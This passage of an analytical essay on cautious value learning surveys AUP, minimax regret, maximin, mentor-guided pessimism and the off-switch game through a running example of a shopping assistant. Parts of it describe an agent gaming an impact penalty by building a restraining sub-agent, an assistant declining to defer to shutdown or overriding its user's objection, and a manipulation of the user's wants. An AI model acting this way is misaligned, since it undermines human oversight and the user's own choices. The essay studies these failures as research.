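| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method penalized every difference from the starting layout. It caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. AUP did better there because it penalizes changes roughly in proportion to how hard they are to reverse, so an agent could move a crate and put it back with little penalty.

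Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary functions gave poor results, although more functions had helped in the small worlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why.

AUP protected the green cells because they were easy to destroy and hard to restore. It would presumably also protect a pattern that people wanted to remove.

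### Setting the weight and gaming the measure

Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP has no principled way to choose λ. Their related method raises the weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. But this requires somebody to recognize the harm. If Alice eats the cake and looks happy, whether the weight should go up depends on whether D1 or D2 is correct.

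A capable agent could also find ways around the measure. *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (Turner, 2020) gives the example of an agent whose auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues that reward, so its measured ability would stay the same while its real power grew. Turner proposed measuring the agent's ability to earn its own task reward instead. Stuart Armstrong replied that the agent could build a second agent to restrain it in just the right way, after which the penalty would be zero forever. More generally, an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what counts as attainable. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong.

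In the same series of essays, on the blog TurnTrout, Turner was 65 percent confident that, for agents less capable than people, some version of AUP would solve the problem of side effects across a very wide range of real tasks.

### What the state of the world reveals

Leaving things alone is attractive partly because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat that arrangement as evidence. If a robot enters a room where a fragile vase has survived, the resident has probably been taking care not to break it. Their method has three steps:

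1. For a given reward function, work out how a noisily rational resident would have acted before the robot arrived.
2. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state the robot sees.
3. Find the reward function that makes this state most likely, and combine it with the robot's task reward.

In grid-world tests, the robot avoided a vase and a toy train, and it picked apples because the basket already contained some. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot inferred that the resident wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery to power it, even when the task reward didn't mention the train. A robot using relative reachability treated using up the battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

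The method failed when a vase stood where the resident would never have walked. The robot couldn't use the intact vase to infer what she wanted, so it broke it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended this to simulated robots with continuous movements. Their program learned to balance fairly well from one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. At running forward, it scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 13,236. A simpler method that only tried to resemble the snapshot scored 6,466 at running from one snapshot, but failed to reproduce the balancing.

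The state of a room can also mislead us about what its owner values. Lindner and colleagues note that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, and that many people usually shape the same surroundings. Biases also shape a person's surroundings. If Alice's kitchen is full of cake tins, a method that assumes noisy rationality infers that she likes cake, but under D2 the tins are there because she kept giving in to temptation.

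Seeing more of the kitchen would not settle this, because D1 and D2 imply the same actions and so make the cake tins equally likely. The method works for vases because almost everyone makes the normative assumption that people don't keep their vases intact by mistake.

### When keeping options open helps

Preserving options avoids much of the trouble that opposite candidates cause, but not all of it. Minimax regret sometimes led the assistant to buy spoiled milk. If the assistant uses all four candidates as auxiliary reward functions, pouring the milk away lowers the best available value from 20 to 4 under D3 and from 20 to 6 under D4. AUP would only discourage the assistant from throwing the milk out, which is a milder mistake than buying it.

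AUP can also block changes that are improvements under every candidate. Suppose a better oven would raise the amounts of toast and cake the assistant can make from 10 to 15 each. Each candidate's best purchase is either cake or toast, so the oven helps whichever candidate is true. AUP adds the two gains of 5 for a penalty of 10 on a scale of 20, the same as for throwing away the toaster. The unanimity rule would allow the oven if the assistant were going to use it well.

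The larger difficulty is that an option is worth keeping only if someone will later know how to use it. If the assistant never learns whether D1 or D2 is true, its best action next week is still worth 3 on average, so waiting gains nothing. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will correct the reward function. For Alice, that correction has to come from evidence that separates D1 from D2, and it remains open whether a cautious assistant can obtain any.

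Alternatively, Alice could keep control and choose for herself. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, not other people's. An assistant that could buy any food next week might still leave Alice with little choice today. Protecting her options directly isn't clearly better, because having more options can leave her worse off if she doesn't always pick the best one. Under D2, Alice takes cake whenever it is there, so she is better off with only toast on the shelf (8) than with both foods (2).

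## Whether the learner can narrow the candidates while hedging

Protecting Alice's toaster helps only if the assistant eventually finds out whether she wants toast. It could act safely for now and drop candidates as evidence comes in, but the evidence can only come from what she does or says, and D1 and D2 predict exactly the same words and actions. The assistant also needs a decision rule that lets it use evidence, and some worst-case rules make it refuse evidence even when gathering it has no downside.

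### Following a signal under maximin

The proposal to build a reduced-impact AI with maximin included a small example of learning. The AI has two candidate utility functions and can bring about one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Value under the first function | Value under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

Without further evidence, maximin selects the compromise, which guarantees 3. Suppose the AI will see a signal that points to the right function with probability 0.75. It can plan to choose A if the signal points to the first function and B if it points to the second. This plan averages 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function, so maximin selects it over the compromise. The AI needs to know the probability of each signal under each function, but it doesn't need a prior over the two functions.

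If the signal is right with probability q, following it guarantees 5q, which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.6. Several weak signals can replace a strong one if their errors are independent. A signal that is right 55 percent of the time is too weak to follow, but the majority of seven such signals is right about 61 percent of the time, just above the threshold.

The AI has to choose its plan before it sees the signal and then stick to it. A signal that points to the first function doesn't rule out the second, under which A is worth 0. If the AI applied maximin again after seeing that signal, it would go back to the compromise.

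Narrowing the candidates also conflicts with the proposal's safety guarantee, which requires the designers to tell the AI everything they know. The more the AI knows at the start, the less its later observations may depend on which utility function is right, so it may learn nothing new. The proposal left this problem open.

### Why watching Alice doesn't help

Suppose the assistant buys cake when a signal points to D1 and toast when it points to D2. If the signal is correct with probability q, this plan averages 14q − 4 under D1 and 14q − 6 under D2. Stocking both foods guarantees 2, so the plan does better under both D1 and D2 if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

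Alice's behavior can't provide such a signal, because both readings reproduce it. Suppose she eats only cake in 80 percent of weeks, and the assistant treats those weeks as signs of D1 and the rest as signs of D2. The signal is then right 80 percent of the time if D1 is true and 20 percent of the time if D2 is true. Following it averages 7.2 under D1 but −3.2 under D2.

For any signal the assistant takes from her behavior, its accuracy under D1 and its accuracy under D2 add up to 1. They can't both be above one half, so the accuracy q that the assistant can guarantee is at most 0.5. In the example with three outcomes, following such a signal guarantees at most 2.5, which is no better than tossing a coin and less than the compromise guarantees.

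Watching Alice for longer or rearranging the kitchen would not help the learner tell D1 from D2 either, because both predict the same behavior from her in every situation. Even fifty years of observation would leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

This limit applies to candidates that agree about all of her behavior. A learner can narrow its set if the candidates make different predictions. Suppose the assistant has one model of temptation, under which Alice ignores cake in a locked cupboard, and one model of good choice, under which she fetches the key. Watching her rules out one of them, but the assistant learns this quickly because somebody kept its list short. A model with somewhat stronger temptation also predicts that she fetches the key. If that model had been on the list, the assistant could not have learned from seeing her fetch the key whether she was tempted or choosing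 well.

### What an answer is worth

Alice's answers to questions about her values are also behavior, and a planner can account for them. So although asking her seems more promising than watching her, the assistant needs an assumption about when people report their values accurately.

Let a be the probability that she says "cake" if cake is better for her, and b the probability that she says "toast" if toast is better for her. In the example with three outcomes, following her answer guarantees the smaller of 5a and 5b. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.9, the guarantee is 3.5, and hearing "toast" triples the odds that toast is better for her (0.9 ÷ 0.3). But under D1 and D2 as they stand, she says "toast" in both cases, so a is 0 and b is 1. Her answer then leaves the odds unchanged, and following it guarantees 0.

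If the assistant asks her how frank she is being, that answer may not be frank either. It could instead ask its original question when there is no cake in the room and nobody else is listening. Most people would probably trust that answer more, but neither her answers nor her choices can settle which conditions are right for asking.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Given an assumption about the answers, a few well-chosen questions can help the learner considerably. The decision rule affects which questions the learner asks. In tests on random problems, Regan and Boutilier found that choosing questions with minimax regret eventually gave higher worst-case values than choosing them with maximin, even though maximin is designed to raise worst-case value. This is probably because the maximin questions were mostly about rewards that the program's own cautious policy would encounter, and not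 about those that could make a rival policy better. The regret program had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, though proving that the policy was nearly optimal took more.

Regan and Boutilier point out that one can turn a question about the size of a reward into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which people find easier to answer. The answer is then also one more choice that a planner could explain.

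A learner can also ask what it may change instead of what things are worth. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot treats every change as forbidden until the user permits it, and it can interrupt the user once, to ask about a limited number of changes. It chooses its question as follows:

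1. It finds the best route for each relevant combination of permitted and forbidden changes.
2. It drops any change that none of these routes involves, such as moving a box in a far corner.
3. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much better another question of the same length might have turned out, given the least favorable set of permissions.
4. It asks the question for which this largest shortfall is smallest.

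If the robot may ask about two things, a simpler method that chooses questions greedily asks whether the robot may open the door and whether it may leave the door open. The minimax-regret method uses its second question to ask about the carpet instead, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a related paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, considers a robot that has no route it knows to be safe. The robot tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

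A badly chosen question can't make this robot less safe as long as the user approves only acceptable changes, because the question affects only what the user has approved. If Alice tells the robot in a weak moment that it can throw away the toaster, it will do so even if she doesn't really find that acceptable.

### Hedging while the answers come in

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions with cautious planning. The work builds on a method in which a person sees several reward functions and picks the one that leads to the best behavior in a given environment. The choice serves as evidence about the true reward function, much as a designer's proxy does in inverse reward design. Liampas asked each question about a batch of environments instead of one, since a single environment may not contain the situations in which two reward functions differ.

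In simulated 12-by-12 grids, the older method came close to the best behavior after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward function. With batches of five environments, the new method identified it after six questions in one setup and three in another. With batches of ten, it needed one question. Each question required a separate answer for every environment in the batch, so the totals were 30, 15 and 10 answers. When Liampas tried using one answer for a whole batch, the program never settled on a reward function.

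While it was still learning, the program planned either for whichever sampled reward function was worst at each step or for the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement among the samples. The cautious plans earned more predictable rewards than plans for the average alone, but early on they kept to very safe routes and earned much less. In one environment, the cautious robots stayed close to where they started. This gap mostly disappeared around the time the program identified the reward function. Liampas warns that a large enough penalty could make an agent choose an action it is certain is harmful over a good one it is unsure about.

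The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function and usually picked the best option. The experiment therefore shows how fast a learner can narrow its candidates when answers are reliable and it knows how reliable they are. Liampas acknowledges that a real person doesn't know the true reward function and would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

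A cautious learner that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids the experience that would show it what is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by giving the agent a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps probabilities for many models of the world and of the mentor. At each step:

1. It takes the most probable models of the world until they cover more than a chosen share β of the total probability, such as 95 percent.
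2. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
4. If the mentor's figure beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Cohen and Hutter proved that if the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

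They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers can't describe the event. For any such event, the agent has a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this model, because the event has never happened. If β is high enough to keep the model in play, any plan that causes the event has a worst value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. (The proof covers only events that the agent's models have enough computing power to detect.)

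The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. If the doomsday model starts with probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to lower this bound to 1 percent. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can help, because the agent then begins with more confidence in the models that match its experience. The exact method takes too much computation unless the set of models is very simple.

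Pessimism also makes the agent ask for help more often. For given beliefs, a higher β lowers the agent's own worst-case figure, so the mentor's figure exceeds it more often. Cohen and Hutter put no finite limit on the number of requests, and a probability of asking that falls to zero doesn't imply one. For example, if the agent asked with probability 1/t at step t, it would average about 7 requests in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million, and it would never stop asking.

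The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

But this agent is unsure only about how the world works, not about what its rewards mean. It sees a reward at every step and tries to maximize it. If Alice were the mentor and the reward came from how pleased she looked while eating, the agent would learn to get at least as much reward as she does, under D2 as well as D1. The guarantee about new events would still be useful to her. For example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably wouldn't throw away the toaster, because nobody in her kitchen has ever done so. But the guarantee wouldn't protect her from cake, because cake has plenty of precedent there.

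### Paying to avoid free evidence

An agent that maximizes its average value under one set of probabilities never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each possible result, and the average value of those actions is at least as high as that of any single action chosen in advance.

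This can fail for an agent that keeps a range of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. The agent can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it is white.

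Before the agent knows which urn the coin has picked, the chance of black is one half, however the marbles are divided. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average, so the agent takes it. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain only white marbles or only black ones. The bet is then worth between −1 and 3 on average, so an agent that uses maximin turns it down and gets 0.

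This happens whichever urn the agent learns about, and the agent can predict it. Not learning is worth 1 and learning is worth 0, so the agent would give up any amount below 1 to stay ignorant. The widening of the range is called *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) had already pointed out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the result that free information is worth having.

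Something similar can happen with Alice's shopping if the assistant can only leave the shelf empty or follow the earlier plan of buying cake on odd dates and toast on even ones. While it doesn't know the date, it follows the plan, which guarantees Alice an average of 1 unit of welfare. Once it sees the date, it knows which food is coming and cancels, because either food alone would harm her under one of the two readings. It would therefore give up almost 1 unit of her welfare to avoid learning the date.

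One reply is to replace maximin with a more permissive rule. Bradley and Steele defend one that allows any option unless some alternative is better under every probability the agent considers possible. They proved that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows the agent to do so. This removes the worst of the problem, but an assistant following the rule may still choose not to look at the evidence.

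Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, replies that such agents value evidence in another sense, because they can defer to their better-informed selves as experts even when their decision rule lets them pay to avoid learning. This defends the agents' rationality more than their usefulness, since an assistant that trusts evidence in this sense may still pay to avoid it.

An agent could also commit itself to a plan in advance. If it decides to bet on black whichever urn the coin picks, the plan is worth 1 under every division of the marbles, and learning which urn was picked does no harm. The example with the signal relied on the same kind of commitment. But committing to a plan means taking actions that look bad by the agent's own rule when the time comes. If Alice gets only cake today, she might reasonably reject the justification that the plan looked balanced before anyone checked the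 date.

### Keeping every candidate above a floor

Even when evidence favors one candidate, there may be reasons not to rule out the others completely. While considering how to judge the harm if an AI learns the wrong values, Armstrong suggested treating uncertainty over plausible reward functions as moral uncertainty and keeping each function's probability above some minimum. Suppose one moral theory leads to a trillion trillion people with superb lives and another to a trillion people with even better lives. By each theory's standards, the other's outcome might be a million times worse than its own. But Armstrong thinks both futures look good to most people now, and he wouldn't accept a 99.9999 percent chance of human extinction to make sure that the AI picked the better theory.

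He also thinks people could come to hold many different values, depending on what happens to them and who persuades them. A floor keeps some weight on the values they might have had. He intended it only for judging outcomes, not for training the AI or guiding its decisions.

A commenter objected that a learner that never rules out a wrong theory will make mistakes forever. Whether it does depends on its decision rule. Suppose D1 is true and the assistant's confidence in it has reached 95 percent, the highest it can go because D2 is never given less than 5 percent. If the assistant averages over the two theories, buying cake is worth 9.2 and stocking both foods is worth 3.9, so it buys cake and Alice loses nothing because of the floor. If it applies maximin to every candidate with a positive probability, it stocks both foods every week, however much evidence comes in. Alice then loses 6 a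 week compared with cake, or 312 a year.

Cohen and Hutter's way of choosing models falls in between. With β at 0.95, an assistant that chose its candidates this way would ignore D2 if the floor were 3 percent but plan for it if the floor were 6 percent. A floor therefore has to be set together with the decision rule, and somebody has to decide which candidates should have one. If D3 and D4 had floors too, a maximin assistant would never buy Alice anything.

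### Whether lasting doubt keeps a learner deferential

A learner that never becomes certain what a person wants might always have a reason to let that person overrule it. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in the 2010s, makes this argument precise. In the game, an assistant can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it and let the person switch the assistant off.

Suppose the assistant is considering replacing both foods with cake, which would gain 6 under D1 and lose 8 under D2. If the two readings are equally likely, acting is worth −1 on average and dropping the plan is worth 0. If Alice would allow the plan exactly when it is good for her, the assistant does best by proposing it and letting her decide. This is worth 3 on average, because she would keep the gain under D1 and block the loss under D2.

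This advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. With 90 percent confidence in D1, acting is worth 4.6 and proposing 5.4. If Alice also makes mistakes, proposing is worth less. Once she decides wrongly more than about 13 percent of the time, acting without her has the higher expected value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected to supporters' conclusion that designers should keep assistants uncertain. He argued that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only while it still expects to learn something from people. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on an average of the possibilities it can't rule out, and it will learn nothing new from a person's attempt to stop it. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, showed that an AI can also lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers misspecify the possible reward functions.

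Alice's case makes Yudkowsky's objection more pressing because the assistant doesn't have to learn anything first. D1 and D2 already predict the same answer from her to any proposal. If that answer is no, proposing the plan is worth 0, the same as dropping it. If it is yes, proposing the plan is worth the same as acting. Asking her is therefore never worth more than the better of acting and dropping the plan. So an assistant with 90 percent confidence in D1 would replace both foods with cake even if she objected, and its confidence would never change.

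Maximin doesn't make the assistant defer either. With D1 and D2 in the set, stocking both foods guarantees Alice 2, while being switched off guarantees her 0. If she is equally likely to reach for the switch under both readings, the assistant has a reason to keep running. To make sure it stops, its designers would have to make it obey her commands regardless of what it believes about her values. If D2 is correct, it would then also obey when she gives in to temptation and orders cake.

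## Whether robustness solves the underdetermination or moves it

Most of the rules that helped Alice worked only after someone had removed D3 and D4 from the candidate set. This suggests an objection to the cautious approach as a whole. Hedging between several readings of a person may require assumptions about her values, just as picking one reading does, though the assumptions are made in less obvious places.

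### The relocation argument

1. If a reward function fits a person's behavior, its negative fits too. A set that relies on behavior alone therefore contains the negative of every candidate.
2. An action that is better than the baseline under a reward function is worse than the baseline under its negative.
3. With such a set, no action is sure to beat the baseline.
4. A learner that guarantees a gain over the baseline must therefore have excluded some candidates.
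5. Behavior doesn't justify the exclusion, because the excluded candidates fit it as well as the rest.
6. The guaranteed gain therefore depends on a normative assumption, which is also what the learner needed in order to pick a single candidate.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are the premises. Armstrong and Mindermann proved step 1 for planners of every kind, so a critic could try to use science, rather than a judgment about values, to narrow the range of planners. They consider one such attempt, in which many biases might be the best use of a limited brain in the environments where people evolved, and a theory of those environments could show which planners are likely. They answer that this looks extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. Such a theory might explain Alice's taste for cake by the scarcity of calories long ago, but the assistant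 couldn't use it to determine whether cake is good for her now.

The second premise is hard to reject because it requires only a shared baseline, not a common scale, and it holds for lotteries as well as single purchases. Keeping options open is a partial exception, because a better oven can raise the value of the best available purchase under both a candidate and its negative. But Alice gets that value only if whoever chooses later knows what she wants.

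A learner that averages can expect a gain without excluding D3 or D4, as long as it gives them low probabilities. Her behavior doesn't determine those probabilities either, so choosing them is a weaker form of the same assumption.

The fifth premise is true, but something other than behavior might still justify an exclusion. If nothing could, nobody could ever reasonably say that a friend had made a mistake. The argument shows that the cautious learner depends on a normative assumption, but not whether that assumption is good, or safer than picking a single reading.

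### What changes under minimax regret

Minimax regret stocks both foods for Alice even with all four readings in the set, so it seems to avoid the argument. But it guarantees only a limit on how far she falls short of the best purchase, and under D3 and D4 stocking both foods is still worse than leaving the shelf empty.

When the set includes every candidate's negative, the rule favors options near the middle of each candidate's range. An option's regret under a candidate is its distance from the top of the range, and its regret under the negative is its distance from the bottom, so an option near the middle keeps both small. D1 runs from −4 to 10, with a midpoint of 3, and D2 runs from −6 to 8, with a midpoint of 1. Stocking both foods is worth 4 under D1 and 2 under D2, one away from each midpoint. An empty shelf is three away from the midpoint under D1. The assistant therefore stocks both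 foods because that option is closest to the middle, regardless of which end of each range is good for Alice.

### Five choices that behavior doesn't settle

A cautious learner needs more than a candidate set. Changing any of the following altered what the assistant did, though Alice's behavior stayed the same:

- **The set.** Adding D3 to D1 and D2 took away maximin's reason to stock both foods and made an empty shelf the safest single purchase.
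- **The zero.** Moving it from an empty shelf to cake made maximin buy cake instead of both foods.
- **The scale.** Tripling D2's values made minimax regret buy toast instead of both foods.
- **The decision rule.** With all four readings, maximin bought nothing, minimax regret bought both foods, and the unanimity rule kept whatever was already there.
- **The available actions.** A wedding cake that the assistant never bought made minimax regret switch from both foods to ordinary cake.

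A learner that commits to D1 needs only the first of these, the choice of D1. Cake is then the best purchase wherever the zero is and whatever the units are. Hedging requires a weaker assumption about Alice but adds assumptions about how to compare the readings of her. Which assumptions it adds depends on the rule. The unanimity rule, for example, never needs units.

### Is the assumption weaker?

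A defender of robustness can accept the relocation argument and reply that the new assumption is much easier to believe. "D1 or D2 is true" holds whenever "D1 is true" does, and also when only D2 is true. Suppose someone gives D1 a 50 percent chance of being true, D2 45 percent and D3 5 percent. Committing to D1 is then wrong half the time, and in those cases the resulting cake is worth −6 or −10 to Alice. Keeping both D1 and D2 is wrong 5 percent of the time, and in those cases stocking both foods is worth −4. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly say that staying close to agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a learner with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

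This is a good reply, but the guarantee still fails completely if the true reading is missing, and the missing reading could be a plausible one. Suppose Alice would be best off not eating between meals, so that any food on the shelf is worth −5 to her. An assistant that considered only D1 and D2 would have guaranteed her at least 2. Adding this reading would have protected her, but it would also have made maximin useless, because the assistant would leave the shelf empty to avoid a loss under any candidate.

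There may also be no single true reading of a person's values to include. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Filan that people have pieces of values for the situations they know, with large contradictions between them, and no "true essence of human value" underneath. On this view, extending those pieces to new situations can go well or badly, and how hard it is to do safely is mostly an empirical question.

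In Armstrong's work, a program produces several candidate meanings for its reward when its training no longer settles what to do. In one example, the program learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it then meets a smiling face marked "sad", it has to consider that its reward could refer to either the face or the word. Armstrong told Filan that stopping at two candidates is "a human judgment of what features are important". People see two features in a picture of one zero above another, but every curve of each digit could also distinguish zeros from ones. Unlabeled pictures can help, because a zero above a one shows that the two digits can differ, but they can't show which digit the designers cared about.

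### Agreement about absurd readings

Hardly anyone would object to leaving out D3. If everyone who might use the assistant shares the assumption that excludes D3, calling that assumption "normative" gives nobody a practical reason to drop it.

Hopster, who writes on climate uncertainty, notes that scholars of environmental risk also agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution, though they dispute nearly everything else about it.

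People agree much less about the cases where the assistant needs help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. People would probably agree to exclude D3 and D4, but not on how strong a temptation has to be before Alice's choice of cake stops counting as evidence of what she values.

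Surveys could settle how far people agree, but not whether their agreement makes an exclusion right, since a whole society can be wrong about what is good for someone.

### Failures that people can see

Another defense of caution is that its failures are easier to notice, so people can repair them sooner. If the assistant leaves the shelf empty, Alice notices the same day and the designers can see that the assistant is useless. If it confidently buys cake and D2 is true, she eats the cake, the assistant's predictions keep coming true, and nobody has a reason to look for a fault.

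Her complaint isn't evidence about her values, however, because all four readings reproduce her behavior. She complains about the empty shelf under all four, including the two on which it does her good. The assistant's designers have to decide that it is too cautious, and to do so they rely on the view that D3 and D4 are absurd. The defense is also weaker when the loss is something people never had, unlike the food that used to be on Alice's shelf. She can't miss a helpful service that an overcautious assistant never mentioned.

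### Harsanyi's critique of maximin

Once an absurd candidate is in the set, maximin lets it block every useful purchase, however improbable the candidate is. The economist John Harsanyi raised this kind of objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose the principles of a just society if they didn't know their own place in it.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the New York job is dull work, whereas taking the Chicago job could mean dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to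 let behavior depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune without regard to its probability.

Suppose that for Alice, D3 has a probability of one in a thousand and D1 and D2 split the rest equally. Stocking both foods is then worth about 3 on average, but maximin still doesn't favor it, because no option has a better worst case than an empty shelf.

Harsanyi adds that maximin doesn't avoid probabilities, because following it amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. This isn't quite right for Alice, but the probabilities implied in her case are hardly more reasonable. With D1, D2 and D3 in the set, no purchase does better on average than leaving the shelf empty only if D1 and D3 each have a probability of one half and D2 has a probability of zero. The assistant therefore acts as if an absurd reading were as likely as a sensible one and the other sensible reading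 were impossible.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no basis in evidence. Crash statistics let us estimate the risk of a flight, but Alice's behavior gives no evidence of how likely D1 is compared with D2. Harsanyi answered that people can't help using such probabilities. If someone offers you either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses, you would be foolish to refuse both, and your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. But this only shows that a choice can be described in terms of probabilities, not which probabilities are right for Alice.

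Rawls also replied that maximin was meant for large institutions, not for small decisions such as which patient a doctor should treat. Harsanyi had described a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin puts the worst-off first, so it gives the dose to the patient with cancer. Harsanyi pointed out that a country faces the same choice when it allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of people, so a larger scale can't make the rule acceptable.

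Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation, for example in studies of income tax, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people. But he thought it gave reasonable results only where it nearly agreed with maximizing the average.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical error. Rawls's setup expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonal concern for everyone's total welfare. If so, they could have agreed on every fact about a society and still chosen different principles for it. Two designers could likewise agree on how probable each interpretation of Alice's values is and still disagree about whether a missed benefit of 10 matters as much as a harm of 10.

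Averaging also handles improbable candidates badly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that can manipulate a person into wanting something easy to supply. Suppose it could condition Alice to want only crackers. It is 99 percent sure that this would override her values, which would be worth −10 to her, but it sees a 1 percent chance that she truly values whatever she ends up pursuing, in which case endless crackers are worth 2,000. On average the manipulation is worth 10.1, more than any of the four purchases under any reading, so averaging would choose it, though maximin would not. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

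### Rules between averaging and maximin

A learner can be cautious without letting any one candidate rule out an option. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes giving more weight to worse outcomes while still counting better ones. One version starts with an option's worst value and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. If D1 and D2 are equally likely, stocking both foods scores 2.5. Adding D3 with a probability of 1 percent lowers the score only to 2.37, so the assistant still buys the food.

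Buchak holds that reasonable people can agree on the probabilities and values of outcomes and still disagree about how much weight to give the bad ones, and that they are unlikely to converge. When choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak would presume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. This is an ethical principle for acting on others' behalf, and data about Alice could not establish it.

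*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) discusses a two-stage rule that doesn't require exact probabilities. The learner first keeps only the options that are best on average under at least one set of probabilities it considers permissible. From these, it picks the option whose lowest average across those sets is highest.

This works surprisingly well for Alice. An empty shelf is the best of the four purchases only if D3 and D4 have a combined probability of at least one half. If the assistant's designers assume that these absurd readings are together less likely than the sensible ones, the first stage removes the empty shelf and the second selects both foods. The designers don't have to exclude D3 and D4 or decide how improbable they are. Their premise is still normative, but it is about as weak as such a premise could be. The assistant does accept some risk. If the combined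 probability of D3 and D4 could be as high as 49 percent, the expected value of stocking both foods could be as low as −0.94.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a version of this dispute. The *precautionary principle* appears in many treaties and in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that no reasonable person could object to weak versions like this one. He argues that strong versions, which demand precaution whenever there is a risk of harm, are incoherent because regulation also creates risks, so the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between."

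The same thing happens with the four readings of Alice if depriving her of something good counts as harming her. Every purchase then harms her under at least one reading, and so does leaving the shelf empty. If harm means only making her worse off than an empty shelf would, the principle gives a clear answer, but that answer comes from choosing the empty shelf as the baseline.

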